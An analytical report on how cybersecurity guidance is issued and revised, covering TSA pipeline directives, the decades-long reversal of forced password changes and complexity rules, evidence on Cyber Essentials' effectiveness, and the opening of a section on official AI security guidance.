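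Outcomes are usually harder to inspect than specific measures, which is also a weakness of the British cloud principles. TSA's solution was to make each operator submit an implementation plan with its own specific measures for achieving the outcomes. Once TSA approves the plan, it inspects the operator against it. An operator with old controllers could therefore put the guarded gateway in its plan, and inspectors would check that the gateway was there. In a document supporting its request to continue collecting this information, TSA (2026) argued that the approved plan removes subjectivity from inspections.

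Some of the subjectivity moved to the approval stage. TSA found that between 2021 and 2023 operators often had to revise and resubmit their plans and records several times because they were confused about the requirements and how much detail TSA wanted. TSA resolved the confusion by meeting with individual companies, and every operator now has an approved plan.

TSA also underestimated the work involved. It later asked three pipeline companies to check its figures and raised its estimate for preparing the yearly assessment plan and report from 40 hours to 160. Its estimate for keeping compliance records doubled to 160 hours. Updating the implementation plan takes about another 400 hours, or two weeks' work for five people. Three companies are a small sample, and TSA acknowledges that the burden varies widely between operators.

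This method depends on having few companies to supervise. TSA applies the directives to about 100 of the more than 2,200 American pipeline operators, chosen mainly for how much energy they carry. These operators move 85% of the country's natural gas and hazardous liquids. TSA could meet each of them, which IASME could hardly do for everyone who applies for Cyber Essentials. TSA also treats the approved plans as sensitive, so operators outside the scheme can't learn from them.

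### Emergency rules that last for years

The directives expire, usually after a year, unless TSA renews them, which gives it a regular opportunity to revise the text. The 2023 version of the July directive added a requirement to test at least two objectives of the company's incident response plan each year (TSA, 2023). *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02E* (2024) marks its changes in bold, so operators can quickly see what is new. Each version cancels the one before it, which avoids the long overlap between old and new editions of Cyber Essentials.

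| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2021 | Colonial finds the ransomware |
| 26 May 2021 | TSA orders operators to report incidents and assess their security |
| 19 July 2021 | TSA orders specific protective measures |
| 21 July 2022 | TSA announces the rewrite based on outcomes |
| July 2023 and July 2024 | TSA renews and revises the rewritten directive |
| 7 November 2024 | TSA publishes a proposed permanent rule |
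| 3 May 2025 | The next version of the rewritten directive takes effect |
| June 2026 | The permanent rule is still not final |

The public record has sometimes lagged behind the orders. *Ratification of Security Directives* (2024) shows that DHS published its notice of the May and July 2023 renewals in April 2024. DHS confirmed the 2024 renewals in January 2025, according to CyberScoop's *TSA extends cyber requirements for pipeline owners*.

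A permanent rule would end the need for renewals, but it has to go through the public consultation that the emergency orders skipped. TSA asked for early views in 2022 and published a full proposal in November 2024, saying it had worked closely with industry (TSA, 2024). The comment period ended in February 2025, and TSA had not issued the final rule by late June 2026, more than five years after the attack on Colonial. TSA produced its temporary order in under three weeks, but the permanent rule has taken far longer than Revision 3 of NIST's 300-page guide, which took about 29 months from the first call for comments.

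TSA's proposal, *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management* (2024), is broader than the directives and would impose cybersecurity requirements on railways and bus companies as well as pipelines. The Congressional Research Service counts 293 organisations, 115 of them pipeline operators, and cites an estimated cost of $2.14 billion over ten years. Most would need a TSA-approved security programme, evaluated every year, while bus companies would mainly have to report incidents. Organisations would have 24 hours to report an incident, twice as long as the May 2021 directive allowed.

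Other agencies have meanwhile written their own rules. The Coast Guard requires ports and ships to report cyber incidents without delay, and CISA's unfinished CIRCIA rule would give most victims 72 hours to report. A pipeline company with a terminal at a port might have to satisfy the TSA, the Coast Guard and CISA. The Congressional Research Service notes that nobody knows how many companies face this overlap. It also thinks the Trump administration's orders to reduce regulation could delay or narrow the TSA rule.

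In January 2026 an appeals court rejected a challenge by the operator of Spokane's airport to cybersecurity requirements that TSA had issued as an emergency in 2023. According to Bloomberg Law's *TSA Defeats Spokane Airport Board's Cybersecurity Rule Challenge* (2026), the court held that TSA has the legal authority to regulate cybersecurity. The ruling puts TSA's emergency orders on firmer legal ground. The case did not concern pipelines, but it suggests that a challenge to the pipeline directives would be difficult. It also reduces the pressure on TSA to finish the permanent rule.

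### What haste cost and what consultation added

TSA wrote the May 2021 directive in less than three weeks and afterwards mostly just extended it. The July directive was also written quickly, but TSA spent more than twice as long on it and still had to rewrite it within a year. The May directive required steps such as naming a coordinator and telephoning CISA, which any company can take whatever equipment it owns. The July directive was harder to get right because it required specific technical protections. These depend on the equipment, and TSA could not know enough about 100 different pipelines without asking the people who ran them. An authority that must act within weeks is therefore less likely to go wrong by ordering companies to report and assess than by telling them how to configure their machines.

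The July directive may still have been worth issuing. It gave operators a reason to start work immediately and gave the 2022 consultation a concrete text to improve. Without it, pipelines would have had no binding protective measures until the rewrite, and perhaps none until the permanent rule. But some operators spent a year under rules that did not suit them, and repeated submissions and meetings followed. It is less clear whether the rushed measures caused any accidents of the kind that NIST describes. The only problems in TSA's published account are confusion and paperwork.

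NIST's slower method let it draw on far more people. The 2011 edition borrowed parts of a British guide to firewalls and of an international industry standard. Staff from the Department of Defense and the research organisation MITRE contributed to Revision 3. The guide thanks commenters for making it better and more useful, and engineers with experience of accidents can supply advice like its caution about updates and scanning.

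It is less clear how much the formal comment period contributed. NIST published the same eight-point summary of changes with the April 2022 draft, since withdrawn, and the final text of September 2023. The length went from 317 pages to 316. Comments may have corrected many details, but the published summaries do not show which ones, so readers cannot tell from them whether the improvements justified another 15 months. A short note on what the comments changed would have helped to answer this.

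Delays to a guide also matter less when people can use the draft, as they evidently did before 2011. An operator could have acted on the 2022 draft of Revision 3 straight away. But a draft order binds nobody, so the rule TSA proposed in November 2024 has no force, and pipeline companies are still bound by the renewed directives.

The two kinds of text also depend on each other. TSA based its proposed rule on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and on goals published by CISA, so years of consultation on those documents will shape what pipeline companies must do. NIST's guide needs somebody to enforce it. Federal agencies have had NIST's advice on protecting operational technology for 15 years, but *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT* (Starks, 2026) reported in October 2026 that government auditors had found agencies failing to take the steps already required of them.

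## Withdrawing advice that proved wrong: the case of passwords

Organisations can also follow wrong official advice for decades, as they did with passwords. They were told to make staff change their passwords regularly and mix letters, numbers and symbols. British and American authorities now advise against both requirements.

### Two rules from 1985

*Department of Defense Password Management Guideline* (Brand and Makey, April 1985) recommended a maximum password life of one year, because a password has more chances to leak the longer someone uses it, and the owner may never notice. Seven weeks later, the National Bureau of Standards imposed the same limit on federal agencies in *Password Usage* (1985). The Bureau, which became NIST in 1988, also discouraged passwords made only of letters, because people would pick names and common words.

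The case for regular changes depended on the new password being "totally independent of the old password", which the Bureau said would remove the risk from a stolen one. Brand and Makey's guideline came close to ensuring this independence, because they wanted computers to generate the passwords. The Bureau let users choose their own, though it wanted them to choose at random if possible.

In practice most organisations let people choose their own passwords, and many shortened the interval between changes. By November 1999 the Department of Energy (1999) required a change at least every six months.

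### What NIST knew in 2004

NIST published SP 800-63, its guide to logging in to government services, in June 2004. A corrected edition, *Electronic Authentication Guideline* (Burr, Dodson and Polk, 2006), estimated in an appendix how hard passwords are to guess, measured in bits of entropy. Each extra bit doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs.

NIST's 2004 Electronic Authentication Guideline based its estimates of password strength on experiments in which the mathematician Claude Shannon asked people to guess the next letter in a piece of English text. It gave a password's first character four bits of entropy and the next seven characters two bits each, so an eight-character password had 18 bits. Checking the password against a dictionary of common passwords added up to six more. Requiring capitals and non-alphabetic characters added another six, which implies 64 times as many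 guesses.

Almost no evidence supported that last bonus. Burr and colleagues wrote that they did "not have much data on the passwords users choose", because system administrators were reluctant to share any. They predicted that people would satisfy the rule in the easiest way, by putting a capital at the start or replacing an s with a $. They called the benefit "probably modest" and told readers to treat the figures as a very rough rule of thumb, but many organisations adopted the rule without the warning.

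Bill Burr, the lead author, had retired by August 2017, when he told the *Wall Street Journal*, "Much of what I did I now regret" (quoted in Reilly, 2017, *Why Your ‘Strong’ Password Isn’t That Strong*). According to Gizmodo, he admitted that his research had come mostly from a 1980s white paper. A longer extract in Slashdot's *The Man Who Wrote the Password Rules Regrets Doing So* gives his view that people forced to change their passwords go from Pa55word!1 to Pa55word!2, which doesn't keep attackers out.

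The appendix does not contain the rule that people should change passwords every 90 days, which press reports also attributed to it. In its worked examples, users change their passwords every two or ten years. One example describes a system that locks an account for a day after six wrong guesses, which limits an attacker to 4,380 guesses in two years. NIST's target allowed about 65,000 guesses, so at that rate the password could have lasted almost 30 years.

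NIST's formula never required frequent password changes, but organisations could still use it to present a 90-day limit as NIST's answer. CSUSM, a campus of California State University, listed several combinations of settings that met NIST's lowest security level. One was an eight-character password with mixed characters and a 90-day life, on a system that locked for 25 minutes after three wrong guesses. An attacker could make 15,552 guesses in 90 days, just under the 16,384 that the formula allowed. CSUSM also listed the same password with a 50-minute lock, which allowed a 180-day life.

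### The first test of forced changes

Twenty-five years after the first advice, Zhang, Monrose and Reiter published *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (2010), which they believed was the first study to measure whether forced password changes work. Their university, the University of North Carolina, made people choose a new password every three months, with at least eight characters including a letter, a digit and a symbol.

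The university gave the researchers 51,141 passwords from 10,374 closed accounts, in the order the owners had used them. The passwords were hashed, meaning scrambled by a one-way calculation. The researchers recovered 31,075 of them with standard cracking tools. They then studied the 7,752 accounts for which they had recovered at least one password that the owner later replaced.

The researchers imitated an attacker who knows an old password and is trying to guess a newer one. Their program made the kind of small edits that people make to their own passwords. For example, it raised a digit, turning "tar!heel1" into "tar!heel2", or moved a block of characters, turning "$steve27" into "27$steve". The main list held 534 edits, and the program could apply up to three in a row. The researchers chose the order by measuring which edits worked most often in four fifths of the accounts, then tested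 that order on the remaining fifth.

| What the attacker can do | Accounts broken |
|---|---|
| Test guesses without limit, for example on a stolen encrypted file | 41%, in under three seconds each on average |
| Same, where the owner had already made such an edit before | 63% |
| Guess on a login page, using only the 50 most successful edits | 17%, in fewer than five guesses on average |

With a strict limit of five guesses on the login page, the attacker got into 13% of accounts, and with ten guesses into 18%.

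The two official rules may also have worked against each other. Zhang and colleagues cracked the weakest passwords most often, as they expected, but they cracked the strongest about twice as often as those in the second-weakest fifth. They suggested that people who had worked hard to invent a good password did not want to invent another. If so, stricter rules on characters make forced changes less useful. They said this needed further tests.

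The 41% figure leaves out 2,622 accounts, mostly ones in which the researchers had cracked no passwords. If an attacker would have failed on all of those, the share falls to about 31%. The study covered only one university and had no comparison group of people who could keep their passwords. It showed that forced changes protect much less than the authorities had assumed, but not that they do more harm than good.

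### From "should not" to "shall not"

NIST had an early chance to reconsider when it revised SP 800-63 in December 2011, 14 months after the study. The revision still contained the material on entropy, as Morgan (2011) noted in a mailing list post, *Password scheme design tool*.

Britain reversed its advice first. On 8 September 2015 CESG and the agency that protected national infrastructure published CESG's *Password Guidance*. In the foreword Ciaran Martin, who then ran GCHQ's cyber security work, acknowledged that "previous CESG guidance" had encouraged the belief that complex passwords are stronger. *Password Guidance* recommended against requiring complex mixtures of characters. It also stated that "Regular password changing harms rather than improves security" and advised organisations to ask for a new password only if they knew or suspected that someone had stolen the old one.

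CESG replaced the controls it withdrew with advice to block the most common passwords, limit wrong guesses and watch for unusual logins. It suggested locking an account after about ten attempts, citing a 2003 study for the number. In a comment on the launch post by CESG (2015), the security engineer Alec Muffett wrote that locking accounts did much more harm than good. One of the drafters replied that they had discussed his points at length, and that a system with no way to spot guessing was also a problem.

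In October 2016 the NCSC explained the change in *The problems with forcing regular password expiry*, where Emma W wrote that the old advice had looked sensible but did not survive "a rigorous, whole-system analysis". The earlier reasoning had considered the attacker but not the user, who has dozens of passwords and responds to each forced change by writing the new one down, reusing another or altering the old one slightly. She added that attackers can often work out the new password from the old, as Zhang and colleagues had found. Neither she nor CESG cited their study, so it has no documented link to the reversal, and neither named an incident.

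NIST followed in June 2017 with SP 800-63B, a complete rewrite that largely agreed with the British guidance, according to Bentham's Gaze, a blog by security researchers. NIST wrote that organisations "should not" impose rules on character types or require periodic password changes. In NIST's publications, as in British government standards, "should" marks only a recommendation, so an agency could keep its 90-day rule and still comply.

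In revision 4, NIST prohibited password composition rules and mandatory periodic changes, which it had previously only advised against. A draft from August 2024 stated that systems "SHALL NOT impose other composition rules", as quoted in Slashdot's *NIST Proposes Barring Some of the Most Nonsensical Password Rules*. *If your organisation still requires users to change passwords periodically* (Pluimers, 2025) pointed out that the wording on both practices had moved from "should not" to "shall not". NIST published the final text in 2025. It also replaced the entropy estimates with an approach based mainly on length. A password that is the only protection for an account must now have at least 15 characters, according to a summary by Rolling Thunder Security.

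| Date | Event | Time since the 1985 guideline | Time since the 2010 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1985 | US defence guideline recommends yearly changes | – | – |
| June 2004 | NIST gives credit for mixed characters | 19 years | – |
| October 2010 | Zhang and colleagues test forced changes | 25½ years | – |
| September 2015 | CESG advises against both rules | 30 years | 5 years |
| June 2017 | NIST: "should not" | 32 years | Under 7 years |
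| 2025 | NIST: "shall not" | 40 years | Almost 15 years |

The evidence took much longer to arrive than CESG then took to respond, but part of it came earlier, in a 1999 study by Anne Adams and Angela Sasse that Zhang and colleagues cite. It found that half of the people who answered the study's questionnaire linked their passwords through a common element, and some used name1, name2 and name3. Counting from that study, CESG took about 16 years to respond.

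### How the old rules outlived the reversal

Changing one document did not change the others that repeated its advice, even within the British government. The UK government's 2014 requirements for Cyber Essentials included a 60-day rule for administrators and described a strong password as one that mixes numbers and letters. According to BISS Ltd, the 60-day rule lasted until March 2017, about 18 months after CESG had called such rules harmful. In the meantime, a firm that followed CESG's newer advice for its administrators risked failing a scheme that CESG had helped to design. In 2016 isecguy complained about the inconsistency in a personal blog post, *The UK Government’s contradictory advice*.

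The NCSC now takes the opposite position in the scheme. It requires applicants to help users choose good passwords, partly by not enforcing regular expiry or complexity. Under the 2026 edition, applicants can also use passkeys instead of passwords.

American defence rules show how a weak control can lead to more controls. A requirement listed in STIG Viewer's *IAIA 1* made users change passwords at least every 90 days. They also had to change at least four characters each time, could not reuse their last ten passwords, and could not change a password more than once in seven days. These additions look like responses to users getting round the main rule. Zhang and colleagues mention a user who changed his password repeatedly until his favourite dropped out of the system's password history and he could use it again.

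Private standards have been slow to change as well. Version 4 of the payment card industry's standard, published in 2022, still requires a new password every 90 days where a password is the only login step, unless the company continuously analyses the security of its accounts. Pluimers's 2025 blog post called for publicly shaming organisations that keep the old rules. It is only one person's complaint, but it suggests that some organisations still had those rules.

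An organisation's own policy can outlast all of these, because somebody has to decide to remove the rule. The manager who does so may get the blame for a later break-in, whereas nobody gets the blame for keeping a rule that every other organisation has.

### Why breaches did not expose the mistake

Thousands of organisations that forced password changes suffered break-ins during those 30 years, yet CESG and the NCSC did not attribute the reversal to any of them. After a breach, investigators ask what would have stopped it, and the answer is usually a control that was missing or too weak. Suppose an attacker guesses the password "Summer2014!" and steals a company's files. The employee may have chosen it because she had to change her password every 90 days and needed one she could remember. The investigator will see a weak password and probably recommend stricter rules.

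Useless controls are even harder to notice. If a company makes staff change their passwords every 90 days and attackers get in through an unpatched server, the report will be about the server. The forgotten passwords and help desk calls that the rule causes every day never appear in an incident report. Comparing breaches at companies with and without the rule might have shown that it was useless, but nearly every company had it, and incident reports don't cover companies that had no breach.

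An incident can give a reason to restore a control that an authority was right to withdraw. CESG wrote in 2015 that critics of forced password changes were right, partly because attackers generally use stolen passwords immediately. In the 2024 thefts from Snowflake's customers, some of the passwords had leaked years earlier and still worked. Regular changes would have blocked some of those logins, and an investigator who looked only at this case could reasonably recommend them. But an attacker who has an old password can often guess the next one, and a second login step, which CESG had suggested for remote accounts in 2015, would have protected the accounts better.

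Incidents sometimes expose a harmful control when the harm is sudden and visible, as with the fire that followed NASA's security patch. But the harm from password rules was spread over millions of people, each of whom lost a little time or chose a slightly worse password.

The evidence against the password rules came instead from questionnaires, an experiment on old accounts and reasoning about how people cope with dozens of passwords. Complaints from users can provide such evidence with less effort, as they did for Cyber Essentials in 2023. An authority that wants to find its useless advice therefore has to ask others to point it out, as NIST did when it invited suggestions for deletions from SP 800-82.

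## Whether revised guidance reduces incidents

Forced password changes apparently went untested for 25 years after the first official advice on them. Cyber Essentials was first tested about a year after its launch, and researchers have since compared it with real breaches and insurance claims. It is easier to study than the other guidance because IASME knows which organisations hold a certificate, whereas NIST can't tell which factories follow its OT guide.

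Guidance can reduce incidents only if its controls would stop real attacks and organisations apply them. Even if certified organisations have fewer incidents, certification may not be the reason, because careful organisations may be more likely to apply for it. Revising the guidance is worthwhile only if the new version works better than the old one, which is even harder to measure.

### Would the controls stop the attacks?

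*Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness* (Such, Vidler and colleagues, 2015), a government-funded study at Lancaster University, assessed the original five controls. The researchers interviewed four small firms (a finance company, a specialist scientific group, a web developer and a hotel business). They used the interviews to draw up a paper model of each firm's network, listing its equipment, software and online services, and did not attack any real system.

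Instead, they picked 200 software flaws at random from the 2013 and 2014 lists in CVE, a public catalogue of known flaws, and replaced any that did not suit the study. They then judged whether the controls would stop a remote attacker from exploiting each flaw with tools that anyone can download or buy. *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, a 2019 paper on the same work by Such, Ciholas and colleagues, reported separate results for the flaws that affected at least one of the four firms.

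| Effect of the controls | All 200 flaws | The 137 flaws that affected a firm |
|---|---|---|
| Fully mitigated | 131 (65.5%) | 95 (69.3%) |
| Partly mitigated | 61 (30.5%) | 40 (29.2%) |
| Not mitigated | 8 (4%) | 2 (1.5%) |

According to the 2015 summary, the controls mitigated more than 99% of the flaws in the firms' networks, but that figure includes flaws that were only partially mitigated. In 59 of the 61 partial cases, the firm would have stayed open to attack until the software's maker released a fix. The flaws that the controls could not mitigate were in products that nobody could repair, so the only remedy was to stop using them.

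The summary also states that the firms would have stopped none of the attacks without the controls. The baseline is a firm with no protection at all, which is unusual. Most of the small firms that answered the researchers' survey already had a firewall, and the hotel business had antivirus software and automatic updates. Certification would have added less to their security than the comparison suggests.

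The result also depends on firms following the rules almost perfectly. It does not cover dishonest employees or tricks such as phishing, in which an attacker deceives someone into giving away a password. The study found that installing updates helped against 87.5% of the flaws, far more than any other control could be expected to, because the sample contained only software flaws. The sample could not include attackers who log in with stolen passwords, as in the Snowflake thefts, because they need no software flaw.

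Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls*, started from real breaches instead. A security company gave the University of Bristol researchers reports on 50 incidents, 45 of which had enough detail to use. For each of the 45, they drew an incident fault tree, a diagram of the steps that led to the harm, and marked the controls in version 3.0 of the Cyber Essentials requirements that could have blocked each step.

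One case involved Black Basta ransomware. It was unclear from the incident report whether the attackers had got in through a phishing email or a software flaw, so the researchers drew both routes. Once inside, the malware created new user accounts, which tighter access control could have prevented. The attackers also used a remote connection that a firewall could have blocked.

Across all 45 cases, the Cyber Essentials controls alone could have blocked 108 of 209 steps. Another 46 steps needed other controls, and 55 needed a combination. Badva and colleagues judged that Cyber Essentials alone would have been enough in 25 cases at the earliest step of the attack, but in only 17 across the whole first phase. The scheme therefore looks useful but incomplete, and how useful it looks depends on how much of the attack the researchers considered.

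The most common extra controls were monitoring network activity, which was relevant in 26 cases, and staff training, which was relevant in 23. Backups would have helped in the nine ransomware cases. Badva and colleagues asked whether the scheme should cover recovery as well as prevention. The NCSC has so far declined to make that change.

The two studies rank individual controls differently. Updates came first in the Lancaster study, but in the Bristol study they were relevant in only 19 of the 45 breaches, fewer than any other Cyber Essentials control. Firewalls and secure configuration were relevant in 39. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers chose their cases. The Lancaster researchers counted flaws whether or not criminals had ever used them, which favours updates. The Bristol researchers looked only at successful attacks, so their sample could not include a firm that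 escaped an attack by installing a fix in time. If the NCSC dropped the rule on updates because of the Bristol ranking, it could be removing a control that already works.

### How many organisations apply them

The government publishes the number of certificates every quarter in *Cyber Essentials management information* (2024). CyberSmart, a company that helps firms get certified, compares these figures in *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026) with the number of British businesses that have employees.

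| Employees | Certificates, year to June 2026 | As a share of businesses that size |
|---|---|---|
| 250 or more | 4,302 | 51.6% |
| 50 to 249 | 9,151 | 23.8% |
| 10 to 49 | 16,237 | 7.4% |
| 1 to 9 | 16,555 | 1.4% |
| All | 46,245 | 3.3% |

These shares are probably too high, because one organisation can hold several certificates and some holders are charities or public bodies. The government's total for the same year is higher, at 61,430, but it counts each Plus certificate in addition to the basic one that every Plus holder must have.

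The overall share of businesses holding a certificate would fall below 1% if it included the roughly 4 million without employees. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* used that wider comparison in 2024, when about 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations held a certificate. Counting only businesses with employees is fairer, since many sole traders have little to protect. Either way, the firms with the fewest security staff are the least likely to certify.

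An organisation can apply the Cyber Essentials controls without buying a certificate. In a 2023 government survey, 20% of businesses said they had controls in all five areas the scheme covers, but such answers are hard to trust. *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), a study for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, included 53 organisations certified to ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, but not to Cyber Essentials. Of these, 42% said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials controls.

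A certificate is better evidence than a survey answer, but it is not proof. IASME found that some firms had updated only the computers its assessors tested. *Mind the security gap*, a University of Strathclyde study, started from the fact that attackers had broken into prominent British organisations while they were certified. Such a breach could happen because a requirement was weak, the certificate did not cover part of the network, or the firm did not follow the rules.

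Revisions may also affect how many organisations stay in the scheme. CyberSmart estimates the renewal rate by dividing the number of recertifications in a quarter by the number of certificates issued a year earlier. The rate fell from 90.1% in the first quarter of 2026 to 84.8% in the second, when version 3.3 took effect. It had also fallen in spring 2025, from 88.4% to 86.3%, when version 3.2 took effect. Some firms may have renewed early to avoid the new version, and stricter marking may have discouraged others from renewing in 2026. But two springs are too few to rule out a seasonal pattern.

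### The claim of 92% fewer insurance claims

To show that Cyber Essentials works, ministers usually say that certified organisations are 92% less likely to claim on their cyber insurance. The figure appeared in September 2024 in IASME's *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024*, without the number of policies or claims behind it. According to Anne W, it comes from the provider of the free insurance included with certification.

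The NCSC had earlier published two lower figures. Its *Annual Review 2022* (2022) reported that certified small and medium-sized firms were 60% less likely to make an insurance claim. A year later the NCSC put the figure at 80%, based on claims in 2022. DSIT described the comparison group for the 80% figure as organisations with the same insurance policy but no certificate.

If the three figures measure the same thing, certified firms went from making 40% as many claims as other firms to making only 8% as many. The drop may not be due to version 3.0, which introduced compulsory MFA in 2022. The insurer may have changed its method or its mix of customers, and small numbers of claims can produce large swings. If 10,000 uncertified firms made 50 claims and 10,000 certified firms made four, the certified firms would have made 92% fewer claims, but six more claims from them would cut that figure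 to 80%.

According to IASME's *Cyber Liability Insurance*, the policy covers only British organisations that have a turnover below £20 million and have certified their whole organisation, and it pays at most £25,000. The figure therefore provides little evidence about large companies, roughly half of which are certified.

Differences in how firms get the insurance could also explain some of the gap. Certified firms receive the policy free, whereas firms without a certificate presumably had to buy it, perhaps because they expected to need it. Certified firms may forget that they have the policy, and some told DSIT's researchers that they already had better cover elsewhere, so they might never claim on the free one.

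Self-selection is a bigger problem. Careful firms are more likely to seek a certificate, and careless ones are more likely to fail the assessment or never apply. In DSIT's survey, certified organisations said they would very likely have adopted the controls anyway, and 76% reported taking further precautions. To see how much this could matter, suppose that 1% of careful firms and 6% of careless firms make a claim each year, and that the certificate has no effect.

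| | Share of careful firms | Share that claim |
|---|---|---|
| Certified firms | 90% | 1.5% |
| Uncertified firms | 20% | 5% |

The certified firms would make 70% fewer claims even though the certificate did nothing. Self-selection is less likely to explain the whole 92%, because even if every careful firm certified and no careless firm did, the careless firms would have to claim at least 12.5 times as often as the careful ones. The controls probably do prevent some claims, but the published figure does not show how many.

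Ministers have made stronger claims than this. In an October 2024 speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, Feryal Clark said "we can now prove" the scheme's security benefits and cited the 92% figure. In January 2026 another minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the scheme was "shown to reduce the likelihood" of a claim by 92%, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes parliamentary records. Six weeks earlier, Narayan had said that the government did not know whether certified organisations had reported incidents in the past year (Parallel Parliament, *Cybercrime*, 2025). The government had also said, in answer to an earlier question, that it did not hold the number of payouts under the policy.

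Some companies require their business partners to certify, which reduces self-selection because careless partners must certify too. The wealth manager St James's Place requires Cyber Essentials Plus across its network of advisers and reports about 80% fewer security incidents. This result is encouraging, but IASME's account gives no incident counts and no comparison with similar firms over the same period.

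### What the government's evaluation measured

DSIT's 2024 evaluation was an opportunity to fill the gap. The consultancy Pye Tait surveyed 606 organisations for it that held or had once held a certificate and 516 that never had, and interviewed 33 of the certificate holders in depth.

The researchers considered collecting data from organisations before they certified and again at least a year later, but chose to compare the two groups at a single point in time because it was quicker and the scheme had already run for years. They also decided not to count successful attacks, which many organisations never experience and others may not admit to, so the evaluation mostly measured what people thought.

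Of the certificate holders surveyed, 82% were confident that the controls protected them against common threats, and 85% believed that the scheme had improved their understanding of the risks. They also rated their concern about falling victim to an attack higher than non-holders did, at 5.8 out of 10 compared with 3.7.

But the organisations without a certificate reported similarly high understanding and confidence. DSIT attributed this to probable overconfidence, which is plausible, since people who have never had an assessment may not know what protections they lack. The survey could also have produced this result if certification had made little difference, and it can't distinguish the two explanations without data on incidents or tests of the organisations' computers.

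Recruitment may also have skewed the answers. The survey depended on certification bodies forwarding it to their customers, and some may not have done so. For the comparison group, the researchers telephoned 8,845 organisations and obtained 491 interviews. Some organisations refused because they did not want to discuss their security.

On one question about incidents, 8% of certificate holders said they had seen fewer since using the scheme to manage risks from suppliers, 35% said they had not and 57% could not tell. DSIT's evaluation relied on the Lancaster study and the 80% insurance figure for evidence that the controls stop attacks, so it does not independently support either.

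### Ranking individual controls

Someone revising a baseline scheme needs to know which controls prevent the most harm, as well as whether the scheme works as a whole. In *Using Data to Prioritize Cybersecurity Investments* (2023), the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared customers' answers to security questions with their later insurance claims. Hardening had the strongest link to fewer incidents. It overlaps with secure configuration, which also did well in the Bristol study. MFA helped mainly the firms that used it everywhere, which fits the NCSC's decision to fail applicants who leave a cloud service without it.

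Rankings like this have the same weakness as the 92% figure, which can make a security measure look better or worse than it is. Daniel Woods and Rainer Böhme reviewed research of this kind in *SoK: Quantifying Cyber Risk* (2021) and found that simple comparisons can make security spending, or even installing updates, look harmful. A bank spends more on security than a bakery but also attracts more attackers, so it may suffer more break-ins. Once researchers allowed for how exposed each organisation was, better security went with fewer break-ins. Comparisons that ignore exposure could therefore understate the benefit of Cyber Essentials, since large firms are more likely to certify and more attractive to criminals.

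Oxford researchers were more pessimistic in *The Relative Effectiveness of widely used Risk Controls*. They concluded that nobody could measure the value of complying with security standards in any "scientific, unambiguous or verifiable sense" unless the organisations that hold the data worked together. For Cyber Essentials, IASME holds the certificates, the insurer holds the claims, and the NCSC and regulators receive incident reports.

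### How to test a revision

None of these studies compares outcomes before and after a particular revision, so they don't measure whether revising the guidance helps. The Lancaster study assessed the 2014 controls by counting flaws, while the Bristol study assessed version 3.0 by counting steps in successful attacks, so their results can't be compared directly. The insurance figures rose from 60% to 92% over the relevant years, but they aren't detailed enough to link the rise to any edition.

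The scheme's timetable allows a better comparison. Certificates last a year, so the version a firm is assessed against depends largely on the month it first certified, which has little to do with how careful it is. Firms due to renew in February or March 2026 would mostly have done so under version 3.2, and those due in May or June under version 3.3. From July 2026 to January 2027, both groups would face the same criminals while certified under different versions. Since both would hold a certificate, comparing them would remove much of the self-selection.

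A fair test would group firms by the date their renewal was due rather than by the edition they used, because firms that renewed early to avoid the stricter rules would otherwise distort the result. Researchers could repeat the comparison for 2024, when no new edition took effect. If firms due in early summer also had fewer incidents that year, the cause would be something other than the revision.

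The main difficulty is that too few firms renew close to the changeover. If 1% of firms suffered a serious incident during those seven months and the new edition prevented a third of these incidents, researchers would need about 12,000 firms in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Only about 6,000 renew in two months, and claims data would cover only some of them, since just over half of the certificate holders in DSIT's survey had taken the free insurance. A study based on claims would have to combine several editions or include firms that renewed further from the changeover.

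The NCSC could make the comparison more reliable by choosing at random which firms moved to a new edition first. Half of the firms due for certification in a given month might use it immediately and the rest at their next renewal. Customers could object that two certificates from the same month meant different things, but certificates under versions 3.2 and 3.3 already exist side by side.

Missing updates are much more common than break-ins, so tracking them would give faster answers. IASME could publish the share of devices that lacked important updates at the first test in Plus audits, before and after April 2026, to show whether the threat of automatic failure had changed what firms do. These figures would not show how many attacks the change prevented. To study that, the government could ask businesses in its regular survey, most recently DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*,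 for permission to match their answers with IASME's records.

Any such study would also have to track firms that gave up their certificates. If a stricter edition drives out the firms with the weakest security, the remaining certificate holders will have fewer incidents on average, even if no firm has become safer.

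## AI agent guidance up to the joint advice of May 2026

When six national authorities published joint advice on AI agents on 1 May 2026, they had two and a half years of official advice on AI in general and decades of advice on ordinary computers, but no certificates or insurance claims to show which controls worked.

### From guidelines to a European standard

The NCSC and CISA released joint guidelines for people who build AI systems on 26 November 2023. CISA (2023) announced that 23 cyber security organisations had signed them. The guidelines cover the design, development, deployment and daily operation of AI systems. SiliconANGLE's *Cross-government cybersecurity best practices announced for safer AI development* (2023) called them "a curious collection of common sense suggestions" that repeated old security advice. The overlap was partly deliberate, because the introduction, as given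 in AI Standards Hub's *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, tells providers to use the guidelines alongside established practice on security, risk and incidents.

The guidelines also advised developers to restrict what an AI component can do if it can take actions, such as changing files. This was early advice on what people now call agents.

DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is a voluntary British government code of 13 principles that builds on the guidelines. DSIT consulted on the plan in the summer of 2024, and 80% of those who replied supported it. DSIT's web page *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) explains that many also wanted help with applying the principles, so DSIT commissioned an implementation guide. The guide's author, John Sotiropoulos, co-leads a list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models, published by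 OWASP, a non-profit group of software security specialists. Industry's view of the risks therefore had a direct route into official advice. DSIT justified the code by the distinct risks of AI and did not cite any incident.

The code is voluntary, but it uses "shall" and "should" in the same way as British government standards. An AI system "shall" have only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function. Designers "should" make human oversight possible, but if they rely on oversight to control a risk, they "shall" maintain technical measures to support it. DSIT also required developers to make AI systems withstand deliberate attacks. This may be impossible, and DSIT acknowledged in a later provision that "a higher level of risk will remain" in AI systems even after organisations apply controls.

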